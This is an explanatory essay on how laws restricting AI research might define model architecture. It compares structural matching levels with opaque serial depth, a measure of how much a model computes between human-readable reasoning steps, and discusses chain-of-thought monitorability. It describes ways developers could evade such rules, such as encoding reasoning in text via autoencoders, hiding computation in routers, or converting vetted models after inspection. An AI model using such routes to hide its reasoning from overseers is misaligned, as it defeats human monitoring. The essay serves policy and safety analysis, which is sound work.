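# What Counts as a Model Architecture in Rules That Restrict AI Research

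## What a rule about model architecture would restrict

An AI model's architecture is the design of its computation, meaning which operations run, in what order, and on what. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside those operations, and training sets them. Some proposals for slowing or steering AI development would regulate the architecture but not the training recipe. The recipe is everything that determines the weights of a given architecture: the data and their order, the training objective, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) with its settings. Under such a rule, developers could keep improving models by training them differently, but only within a vetted architecture, one that some authority has examined and approved.

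Suppose a company lets an AI system design its successor, on condition that the successor keeps to a vetted architecture. The vetted design is a language model in which many of the layers contain a router, a small component that sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. The system proposes a successor with the same layers in the same order, but with a new routing method, a new optimizer, and a context (the stretch of text the model can take in at once) eight times as long. Does the proposal comply?

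The optimizer seems to be part of the training recipe rather than the architecture, since it affects the finished model only through the weights. The longer context might require changing only one number in a settings file, or it might require a different way of encoding each word's position. Everyone would agree that the router is part of the model's computation, but it is a small part, and the layers around it are unchanged. An official guided only by the words "vetted architecture" could defend either answer about whether the architecture had changed.

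According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a US bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. A rule on vetted architectures would go further and restrict how those models are designed.

### The transformer, its configuration and its training

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the transformer as the architecture behind nearly all frontier AI systems, so any early list of vetted designs would presumably be mostly transformers.

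A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then turns each number into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

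Attention moves information between tokens. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model needs the plural of "keys" in order to continue with "are", and attention is what carries that information to the last position. For each token *i* the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, giving a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

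$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

*d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The exponentials make every *a* positive and the division makes them sum to one, so the better a token's key matches the query, the larger its share of the average. A real layer does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads", and combines the results.

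The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original width. In the opening example's vetted design, the sub-networks behind the router replace this single network.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, through what engineers call a residual connection, so a layer amounts to

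$$x \leftarrow x+\text{Attention}(x),\qquad x \leftarrow x+\text{FeedForward}(x)$$

together with a normalization step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. The vector is a running sum, and each layer contributes a correction to it. At the top of the stack, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

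Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, classify the parts of such a system for legal purposes. They count the weights of the embeddings, unembeddings, attention, feed-forward networks and layer normalization as part of the model, but not the intermediate vectors, which are recomputed for each input. Their operational definition of a model is "trained parameters and their architecture", where the architecture is the computational specification needed to run those parameters. This definition includes the router but excludes the optimizer, which isn't needed after training. It doesn't settle whether context length is part of the architecture, because the same weights will often run, well or badly, on longer text than the developer intended.

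Developers who publish a model usually ship the weights with a configuration file, a short list of settings: the number of layers, the width of the vectors, the number of attention heads, the size of the feed-forward networks and of the vocabulary, the maximum context and, if the model has a router, the number of sub-networks and how many each token uses. The operations are in separate program code, which the file only names, and a programmer can rewrite that code without changing any setting. An inspector who compared only configuration files would therefore flag the longer context in the opening example but could miss the new router.

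Before training, a model's weights are random and its output is noise. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The optimizer then adjusts the weights, and the process repeats. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Models that reason at length before answering acquire much of that ability at this stage. Post-training ordinarily changes only the weights, so two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in knowledge and behavior.

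### Why anyone would restrict the design

Even if much depends on the weights, one justification for a rule about design is that safety evidence from one architecture may not carry over to another.

The best-developed example concerns chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that current models write out in ordinary language before they answer. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain that this matters in practice because an overseer who reads a worrying intention in those steps can intervene. Korbak and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the transformer's architecture. Attention can carry a result from layer 40 to layer 41 and above at later tokens, but never down to layer 3. A result can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which enters again through the embedding table. A long enough chain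 of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text. If a design fed its internal vectors straight back to the lower layers, this would no longer be necessary, and a safety argument that relied on it would no longer hold.

This only partly supports a rule on architecture, because such a rule can protect only the safety evidence that follows from the architecture. The architecture forces long reasoning to pass through tokens, but it doesn't ensure that people can understand them. Korbak and colleagues attribute the tokens' readability to a tendency to use language as humans do, which models acquire in pre-training, and they warn that heavy reinforcement learning might erode it. A developer could therefore lose readable reasoning by changing the training while keeping the vetted architecture. Much other safety evidence also concerns particular weights. For example, a test of which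 requests a model refuses has to be repeated for the next model even if the architecture is identical.

The other justification is timing, since an examiner can read a design's code before anyone has paid to train the model. In a 2026 online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is reasoning in streams of numbers instead of words), one participant argued that a dispute over a finished model comes at the worst moment. By then many people have worked hard on the model and have strong incentives to ship it, and going back to the old architecture means paying for another training run. The participant expected half-measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" the problem.

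Another participant thought the opposite, that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence that it does harm. The reply was that such evidence may come too late. A new design might leave the first model about as good at hidden reasoning as earlier models, and only make later generations improve at it faster. After a few generations, a company may be too committed to the design to abandon it.

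Both have a point, and the disagreement depends on how much an examiner can tell from a design alone. If an examiner can tell very little, early inspection takes little effort but gives no grounds for refusing anything. Examining prototypes would partly solve this problem. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report on promising research models as well as released ones, partly because companies lose less by dropping a bad architecture early in development.

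### Approved lists, freezes and bans on a named feature

Rules about architecture come in three kinds. An approved list permits the designs on it and forbids everything else. A freeze permits designs that were in use on a certain date and forbids new ones. A ban on a named feature permits every design without that feature.

Approved lists, freezes and bans put the burden of vagueness on different people. Under an approved list or a freeze, a developer with an unusual design has to show that it is really an old one. Under a ban, the authority has to show that the design has the forbidden feature, and a design that nobody foresaw is legal by default. An approved list also needs a test for whether a new design is the same as one on the list. Sun and colleagues point to ISO 704, an international standard on terminology, which treats a definition that only lists instances as inadequate. In the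 opening example, the official has the approved design but lacks such a test for its successor.

Sun and colleagues' other criteria are harder for a rule about architecture to meet. They write that a non-specialist should be able to decide from the text of a legal definition alone what falls under it, and that each element should correspond to something an inspector can observe or find in documents. Architecture meets the requirement about documents reasonably well, since the code exists. But they also want definitions to be technology-neutral, describing what a thing does and not how it does it, and a rule that names designs is deliberately specific to a technology.

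All three kinds exist only as proposals. The approved list is the least developed, and the closest bills in Congress would license something other than architectures. The MONITOR Act would require approval of each advanced model before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so the approval would apply to a trained model. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require laboratories to obtain permits for work on "advanced" AI and let a new department define that term, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The closest text to a freeze is a draft treaty article, *Article VIII*, which does not mention architecture but would restrict improvements to the methods used to create frontier models. Calls to ban a named feature have mostly concerned neuralese. *What is neuralese?*,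 a campaigning post, calls for regulation against it after a press report that OpenAI's Astra model runs some of its layers in a loop.

Even people who want that ban disagree about whether it can be written. In the discussion of neuralese, one contributor thought the idea was too vague for binding rules that an authority could enforce consistently. Another replied that a prohibition is feasible because designs with no limit on how long they can compute between readable steps have a precise mathematical definition. They may have been using the word differently, the first for any loss of readable reasoning, including losses through training, and the second for a class of designs.

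No statute or international agreement in force appears to limit which architectures a developer may use. The frontier AI laws and codes that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares cover matters such as model weight security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The commitment that six companies made at the White House in September 2026 centers on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The US administration's framework for approving models might limit architectures, but the administration had not published the text when Conner (2026) wrote about it in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

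The bill that comes closest to a rule about model architecture is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. It would let CAISI hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models" (quoted in Hashim et al.). Deciding whether a new router is an "input" would raise the opening question again.

### Four positions and the cases that divide them

There are four main approaches to deciding what a rule about architecture would restrict. The first defines an architecture by its structure, as a list of components or a computation graph (the network of operations and the links between them), and treats a design as new when these change. The second uses a measured property of the computation, chiefly opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. The third does not define architecture, and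 instead limits what finished models can do or restricts all research that makes models more capable. The fourth leaves the definition loose and has an authority judge each change that developers submit to an approved design.

The second of these is the closest to a working procedure, because Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes how to express it as a number.

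The four positions would have quite different effects on the proposed successor. A strict structural rule would block it because of the router, while a looser one might allow it. The optimizer would not change the model's opaque serial depth, and a router that picks among sub-networks of the same depth might barely change it. A limit on outcomes could not be applied until someone had trained the successor. A case-by-case authority would want a written description of all three changes, including the optimizer if its remit covered it.

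Ordinary engineering produces many more such cases, from new forms of attention to layers added to a network after training. For each one, we need to know whether the change makes a new architecture under each position. We also need to know how much training it takes to convert an existing model to the new design while keeping most of its weights, as a share of the original pre-training. If the share is small, a developer could train a model in a vetted architecture, pass inspection and convert it afterwards. Where a position allows a change, we also have to ask what else it would allow on the same grounds. For instance, a rule that allows any new router needs a provision to stop developers from putting a forbidden computation inside the router.

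## Defining architecture by structure

Under a structural definition, two designs are the same architecture if their computation graphs match, and the rule's drafters must specify how closely they must match.

The main appeal of comparing graphs is that an inspector can do it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger opened the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* by proposing a limit on how finished models perform. One participant argued for judging early instead, and gave two reasons for preferring a commitment about architecture.

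The first was that a dispute is hard to win once the model exists, because of the costs and incentives described earlier. Under a limit on performance, the dispute would also recur with every new model, over evidence that is hard to judge. Staff would argue about whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities and whether test results apply to real use.

The second argument was that tests cover only a few behaviors that people already know to look for. Overseers can learn about many others by reading the reasoning that current models write out, so a company that relied on tests alone would overestimate how safe its model was. The participant wanted both commitments, partly because the one on architecture would give researchers more time to learn to interpret models' internals.

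Comparing graphs can avoid disputes over whether a design counts as neuralese, but only if the rule specifies how similar two graphs must be. The second argument also doesn't justify a full structural definition, because it is a reason to keep designs that force long reasoning into text, but not to control how a layer normalizes its vectors.

Delaney and colleagues also argue that competition could lead a company to abandon readable designs, because reasoning outside human language might deliver similar performance at lower cost and the company may fear that its rivals will switch first. An agreement between rivals works better if each can check that the others are complying. Comparing code is probably easier than agreeing on one another's test results, although the companies would have to let an inspector see the code.

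### Four levels of strictness

A rule could require a match at any of four levels:

- **Level 1, exact configuration:** the same operations, connected in the same way, with every size unchanged.
- **Level 2, same operations at any size:** the same connections, but the developer may change the width, the number of layers and other dimensions.
- **Level 3, same block types in any arrangement:** the developer may reorder, repeat or reconnect the components, but may not add a new type.
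- **Level 4, same family:** anything that counts as, say, a transformer.

A published model shows where these differ. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full configuration of an open-weight model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, vectors of width 4,096, and 32 attention heads, each with its own keys and values. Three-quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. Suppose this is the vetted architecture and a developer changes one thing at a time.

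**Width.** The developer widens the vectors from 4,096 to 5,120, the width used in the 32-billion-parameter version. The weight matrices grow, but every operation and connection stays the same. The result is a new architecture only under level 1.

**Key-value heads.** The developer cuts the sets of keys and values from 32 to 8, so that four query heads share each set. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, this saves 384 of 512 mebibytes of memory per layer when the model runs, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). Level 1 forbids the change. Level 2 allows it if the number of heads that share a set counts as a size. A programmer would probably count it as one, because setting the number to one gives back the original design. But engineers call the original "multi-head" attention and the new version "grouped-query" attention, so a rule based on names would treat them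 as different operations.

**Normalization.** Olmo 3 normalizes what comes out of each component before adding it to the running vector. The developer normalizes what goes in instead:

$$x \leftarrow x+\text{Norm}(\text{Attention}(x)) \quad\text{becomes}\quad x \leftarrow x+\text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

The operations are the same but the connections differ, so the change breaks level 2 and passes level 3. Developers make changes like this between versions. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the first OLMo models normalized inputs, while OLMo 2 normalizes outputs. This was one of several changes meant to make training more stable and improve performance. OLMo 2 also uses a different normalization formula. Whether that breaks level 3 depends on whether "normalization" is one block type or several.

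**Attention type.** The developer replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, as Merrill and colleagues did. Gated DeltaNet keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The resulting model has a new type of block, so it breaks level 3. Level 4 is harder to apply because a quarter of the layers still use ordinary attention. Merrill and colleagues write that the new component "fits seamlessly into the overall transformer architecture", but they also contrast their hybrid with "pure transformers" and describe such a switch as a move to a fundamentally different architecture.

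| Change to Olmo 3 7B | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, 4,096 to 5,120 | New | Same | Same | Same |
| Key-value heads, 32 to 8 | New | Same, if sharing counts as a size | Same | Same |
| Normalization, outputs to inputs | New | New | Same | Same |
| Sliding-window attention to Gated DeltaNet | New | New | New | Unclear |

Developers rarely change one component in isolation. Gated DeltaNet needs more parameters than the attention it replaces, so Merrill and colleagues also cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 and changed their dimensions to keep the two models comparable. A developer seeking approval for one new component would usually also need permission to resize the components around it.

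### Too strict or too loose

Level 1 would cover a great deal of routine work. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for comparing architectures with the data and tokenizer held fixed. One of its standard procedures measures how a single design improves with scale by training four to six model sizes at each of five computing budgets, for a total of 20 to 30 runs. Under level 1, every distinct size would be a separate architecture. An exemption for small experiments would help, but developers also release models in several sizes. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists four Qwen 3 models without routers, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each with a different configuration.

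Level 2 does not restrict resizing, and it is close to how engineers already label models. *GGUF format* documents a file format in which one field holds the architecture's name, such as "llama" or "gpt2", and separate fields hold the sizes.

The authority would still have a heavy caseload. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) reports more than 400 architectures in the company's public code library, including models for images and audio. The library has gained one to three models a week for five years, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*. If each needed its own approval, the authority would face roughly 50 to 150 applications a year, not counting designs that companies tried but never published.

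Loosening the rule to level 4 would remove most of this work and most of the restriction. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and a rule that allowed any transformer would allow nearly every prominent language model published since. Level 3 would restrict more, but because it permits "any arrangement", it would allow a model to send a layer's output back to lower layers without writing a token, which requires no new type of block. Such loops remove the feature that made the transformer's reasoning easier to oversee. A drafter could exclude them, but the rule would then depend on a property of the computation as well as on a list of parts.

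A close structural match also doesn't guarantee that two models will behave alike. For *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that differed in normalization, shared key-value heads, sliding windows and the length of text used in pre-training. They kept the data, the tokenizer and the later training on long texts the same. On a test with texts of about 32,000 tokens, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Level 3 would treat nearly all of these models as one architecture.

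The effects also depended on one another. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without shared key-value heads, but by an average of 9 points in models with them. Ordinary tests on short texts did little to predict these losses. Even after 50 billion tokens of training on long texts, the worst design still scored below what the Llama 3 design had reached after one billion.

Bertsch and colleagues measured performance on long texts, not safety. Their results make it risky to assume that safety evidence carries over between similar designs, but they don't show that it fails to. The results also support the case for regulating structure, since the performance differences came from the design and persisted when the training recipe was the same.

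If a rule has to use one of the four levels, level 2 seems the most workable, perhaps with a permitted range for each size. It lets developers scale a design and still covers new connections. However, an authority must examine many small changes to normalization and similar details, most of which probably have nothing to do with the reason for the rule.

### How existing texts use the word

Sun and colleagues, who define a model as trained parameters plus architecture, distinguish two senses of "architecture". The broad sense is a design family, such as the transformer, and corresponds to level 4. The narrow sense is the full computation graph, with the exact connections and operations that turn inputs into outputs. They adopt the narrow sense because weights can't produce outputs without a specification of how to apply them. That specification has to include the dimensions of every matrix,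 so their definition is close to level 1.

This determines what belongs to a given model, but not when a changed model becomes a new one. Sun and colleagues explicitly leave open how large a modification must be to create a new model with its own legal obligations. A rule on vetted architectures would need an answer to much the same question.

The EU AI Act uses the word more loosely. Its Annex XI, which lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, doesn't define architecture. One item is "the architecture and number of parameters", which suggests that size is separate from architecture. Training methods come under a different item, but that item also covers "the design specifications of the model", so the Annex doesn't fully separate design from training. The Annex also uses "system architecture" in a different sense, to mean the way software components fit together.

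The form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a better idea of the detail that officials expect. It recommends 20 words for the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, so an answer at level 4 is enough. It recommends another 100 words for the model's design specifications and 400 for the training process, where the example mentions the Adam optimizer. The form therefore treats the optimizer as part of training, as most engineers would. This is adequate for documentation, because a developer who describes normalization under the wrong heading has still disclosed it. Under a rule that allowed only vetted architectures, the heading could decide whether the model was legal.

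### Parts that exist only during training

Some components help train a model and are then removed. In multi-token prediction, developers attach extra output modules, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead than the next one. Training these heads also adjusts the layers they share with the rest of the model. The developer can delete the heads before release, and the model then predicts one token at a time as usual. In that case, the training graph had parts that the deployed graph lacks.

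Sun and colleagues' definition covers only what is needed to run the finished model, so it includes the deployed graph and excludes the deleted heads. However, they also place training data within the scope of the model because the data shape its parameters. Deleted heads shape the parameters too, so the same reasoning would include them.

A model's structure can also change during training, as Olmo Hybrid's did. During pre-training and the next stage, the model used rotary position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text by rotating its query and key vectors. Merrill and colleagues removed the encoding for the last stage, which used long texts, and released the model without it. On a test at about 64,000 tokens, this version scored 85.0, compared with 76.9 for one that kept the encoding in a modified form. An inspector who approved the graph at the start of training would have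 approved a different graph from the one in the released model.

Whether a rule should judge the training graph or the deployed graph depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to preserve safety evidence that follows from the design, the deployed graph matters most. Heads deleted before deployment should then be classed with the optimizer, because they affect the finished model only through its weights. If the purpose is to slow the growth of capabilities, excluding these heads makes less sense, because developers add them to get a better model.

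Even a rule about deployed graphs would need a second inspection at release. A developer can keep the extra heads and use them to draft several tokens at once for the main model to check, which speeds up text generation. The heads are then part of the deployed computation, although no weight has changed since training. Inspecting again loses some of the advantage of judging early, but inspectors would only have to compare two graphs, without arguing again about test results. For this comparison, the rule would have to require developers to file the graph for each stage of training and for the released model, and specify which of them the approval covers.

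## Defining architecture by a measured property: opaque serial depth

Structural rules restrict many harmless changes, and a level 3 rule still permits the loops that matter most. A drafter who wants to keep long reasoning in readable text could write that requirement into the rule directly. The authority would measure how much a design can compute between readable steps, set a limit, and let developers change anything else.

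People can disagree about what counts as a layer, even though layers are the obvious unit for such a measurement. Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask whether a normalization step is its own layer and whether attention should count for more than a single matrix multiplication. They avoid these questions by using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

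### Counting steps in a circuit

A circuit here is a diagram that breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. Each gate takes one or two numbers and passes its result only forward. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth is roughly the time the calculation would take with unlimited processors.

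Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. Adding them one after another gives a circuit of depth seven. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, gives a depth of three. In general, a sum of *n* numbers needs depth ⌈log₂ *n*⌉, the base-2 logarithm of *n* rounded up.

The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so a clumsy program doesn't make a network deeper:

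$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

Here *f* is the function that the network computes with weights θ, *C* is any circuit of permitted size that computes *f*, and *P* is a path through that circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the number of gates to be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without such a limit, *C* could be a table listing the output for every input, which can be fairly shallow but is too large to build.

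The paper illustrates the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds them (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
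- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would more than triple the number of weights but add only two steps, because each of the two sums becomes one step deeper. A third hidden layer of four units would add four steps but far fewer weights. A limit on depth therefore mainly restricts how many operations a developer stacks, and hardly restricts their width.

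### From circuits to language models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a language model by treating all the computation it does to answer a prompt as one large circuit and marking the points that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between marked points. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is a marked point, so the deepest stretch is one pass through the layers. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has barely more opaque serial depth than one that writes ten.

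The researchers counted the steps by hand for the Gemma 3 family of open-weight models, using the longest text each model supports. They also wrote a program that counts the steps from a model's code.

| Model | Layers | Depth for a text of *T* tokens | Depth at longest text | Automatic count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 | 7,958 |
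| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers have attention that reaches back only 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The four layers with full attention each have a depth of 181 at the longest text length, and the steps before and after the layers add 48. The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest and 2.6 times the depth.

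Some researchers have built models that skip the written token and feed the final hidden vector back in as the next input. If nobody can read those vectors, the opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. If a model can also store hidden vectors in a memory that lasts from one query to the next, and later read and rewrite them, its size and the length of its text no longer limit the depth.

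Complexity theory gives a reason to care about opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time, such as planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. A model with low opaque serial depth should therefore have trouble planning at length without writing anything down. But these results describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, so a regulator can't use them to determine which depth is safe.

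### What makes a step readable

The count depends heavily on which points people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of a readable point. They suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point, or asking what training optimized that point to do. Redwood Research developed the second approach into conditions that an examiner could apply before training.

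The basic condition is that pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code, images or audio. Output from other models also qualifies if it came from points that meet the same conditions. This condition alone would be easy to evade, because a developer could keep a nominal text step and route the real reasoning around it or hide the reasoning inside it. The remaining conditions are meant to prevent this.

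Developers may not expand the output space. Practically every token that can appear at the readable point must have either a meaning from pre-training or an assigned meaning that people understand, such as marking the end of a text. This rules out feeding hidden vectors back into the model, as Meta's COCONUT does. It also rules out "abstract chain of thought", in which developers add new tokens to the vocabulary and train the model to reason with them, without tying them to any human language. Blends of several tokens are excluded too, because the model never received such blends as input during pre-training.

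Developers also may not turn text tokens into a code for something else. Redwood Research has in mind the use of a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's hidden vectors in words and reconstructs the vectors from the description. A developer could put one between successive passes of a model, turning every hidden vector into a block of text and back. Each pass would formally start and end in language, but the clause doesn't count this text as readable, because training would reward it only for letting the tool rebuild the vector. With long enough blocks, the system would work just like one that passed the vectors directly.

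Finally, training may not pass gradients (the effects of small changes on the error) back through the tokens. In current models, picking a token interrupts the gradient, so gradients from the layers that process a token can't directly adjust the layers that produced it. Without that barrier, training could shift the tokens toward whatever was most useful to the next pass, whether or not people could understand it. Redwood Research thinks the other clauses probably cover this already, but lists it separately because it seems an especially likely way for tokens to lose their meaning. Ordinary reinforcement learning remains legal because its gradients start at the token and don't pass through it.

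The clause about blends conflicts with the view of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who conclude that a blend of tokens should count as readable because it is still made of tokens and the training is unchanged. For a model that reasons in 1,000 such steps, the two definitions give opaque serial depths that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

### The formula

Redwood Research also changed the counting. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer, the result is approximately

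$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\bigr)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width of the vectors and *S* the length of the text in tokens. The terms in *d* come mostly from matrix multiplications, which are sums over the entries of a vector. The term in *S* comes from attention, which sums over the text. The 17 is made up of 7 for attention heads with 128 entries each, 2 for a feed-forward network four times as wide as the vectors, and 8 for the remaining small operations.

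For a model with 60 layers, vectors of width 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context would raise the model's depth to 5,220, doubling the width would raise it to 5,400, and doubling the number of layers would raise it to 10,320. If the model fed its hidden vectors back in for 1,000 steps of reasoning, its depth would be about 5.2 million.

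Most of the changes to Olmo 3 that are classified differently at different structural levels have little effect on its opaque serial depth. By the formula, widening its vectors from 4,096 to 5,120 adds four steps to each of its 32 layers, or 128 in all. Sharing keys and values between heads adds none, and moving the normalization changes the count by at most a few steps per layer. A developer could make all three changes without coming near any plausible limit on depth.

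### Setting a limit

Nobody can compute the exact minimum depth of a large model, because that would mean searching through every possible circuit. But anyone can exhibit one circuit that computes the model's function, which proves that the minimum depth is no greater than that circuit's. This method suits an approval process fairly well, since the developer has to produce a circuit below the limit and the examiner only has to check it. It would work badly for a prosecution, because a count above the limit doesn't prove that the model exceeds it when a shallower circuit might exist.

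The count also depends on how much effort goes into finding ways to lower it. Redwood Research puts Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind obtained. Part of the difference comes from Redwood's more flexible gates, which can handle two 16-bit numbers as one or combine several operations, and part comes from doing more in parallel. In the DeepMind count, four normalization steps account for 68 of the 169 steps in a typical layer, while Redwood does most of that work alongside the matrix multiplications. The automatic counts are about 28% higher than the hand counts, but take seconds instead of hours.

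A legal limit would therefore have to specify the counting method as well as the number. Redwood Research recommends reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, using the same shortcuts to calculate both. It proposes the measure for disclosure, not as a legal limit. Companies would publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, and outsiders would verify the reported depths. Redwood thinks staff interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough to verify them without showing outsiders the design. That is less intrusive than a structural rule, which requires an inspector to read the code.

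If a government did want a limit, it could set one that leaves ample room for ordinary progress. By Redwood Research's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Among such models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would rise by about 22% a year. A limit of 34,000 would allow three to four years of that growth and still exclude the model with 1,000 hidden steps, whose depth is about 150 times the limit. Looped models, which run some of their layers several times per token, could fall on either side of the limit.

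### Training as part of the definition

Opaque serial depth seems to meet the main requirement of a rule about architecture, since it describes a computation and an examiner can estimate it from code. But it depends on more than the model's design.

Suppose two developers use the 60-layer design above with identical code. One pre-trains the model on human text and then applies reinforcement learning. The other starts from random weights and uses only reinforcement learning on puzzles, so each token's use comes entirely from that training. The first model's tokens are readable, and its opaque serial depth is 5,160. The second model's tokens never had a human meaning, so the depth count continues through them and is 1,000 times higher after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. An inspector could not detect this difference by comparing the two computation graphs, because they are identical.

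Redwood Research concedes that its definition includes "a requirement on the training process" and calls this a messy part of the definition. To apply the definition, an examiner needs to know the architecture, the training recipe and the developer's deployment plans. This requirement conflicts with the idea of regulating the architecture while leaving the training recipe unregulated.

The conflict is limited because the examiner needs to know only three things about the training recipe: what the pre-training data were, whether gradients pass through tokens, and whether any stage trains the model to use text as a code. The optimizer, the order of the data and the amount of reinforcement learning don't affect the count. A limit on opaque serial depth would therefore work as an architecture rule with a short list of forbidden training methods. An examiner could still apply it before training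 starts, but the developer could later change the recipe without changing the design, so someone would have to check the training records as well as the graph.

The definition is weakest on training data. A model's output counts as human-understandable if it came from readable points, so each generation of models can learn from the last. Text several generations removed from anything a person wrote would still qualify, even if it had become hard to follow. Redwood Research suggests that companies disclose when they train a model on the output of a model with high opaque serial depth.

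An alternative definition would ignore training and count a step as readable if the model could pass only a small number of bits through it, whatever those bits meant. An inspector could apply this rule to the graph alone, but it would give odd results. Abstract chain of thought would pass because each invented token carries few bits, even though nobody can read it. A model that drafts thousands of words at once would fail even if every word were plain English. Redwood Research also points out that stored intermediate results could carry information around the narrow step, so the rule would need extra conditions to distinguish harmless storage from evasion.

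### Errors in both directions

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, scores much higher on opaque serial depth than comparable transformers. The largest contribution comes from a procedure that normalizes a set of just 16 numbers by repeating steps that must run in sequence. It runs twice in each of the model's 61 layers and adds about 100 steps each time, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure does very little arithmetic and contains no learned weights, so it can't do any hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls the high score a flaw in its definition.

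It suggests several remedies. A developer could ask for an exemption by showing that the long sequence performs little computation and uses few learned weights. The definition could also allow gates that take in more data, so that the whole procedure fits into one gate. But then a learned component with few inputs and outputs might also fit into one gate, unless the weights counted as inputs. Neither remedy would settle every case. Kimi-K3's form of attention also raises its measured depth, and Redwood Research thinks the extra depth there is a real, if smaller, concern. An authority would probably end up granting exemptions one by one.

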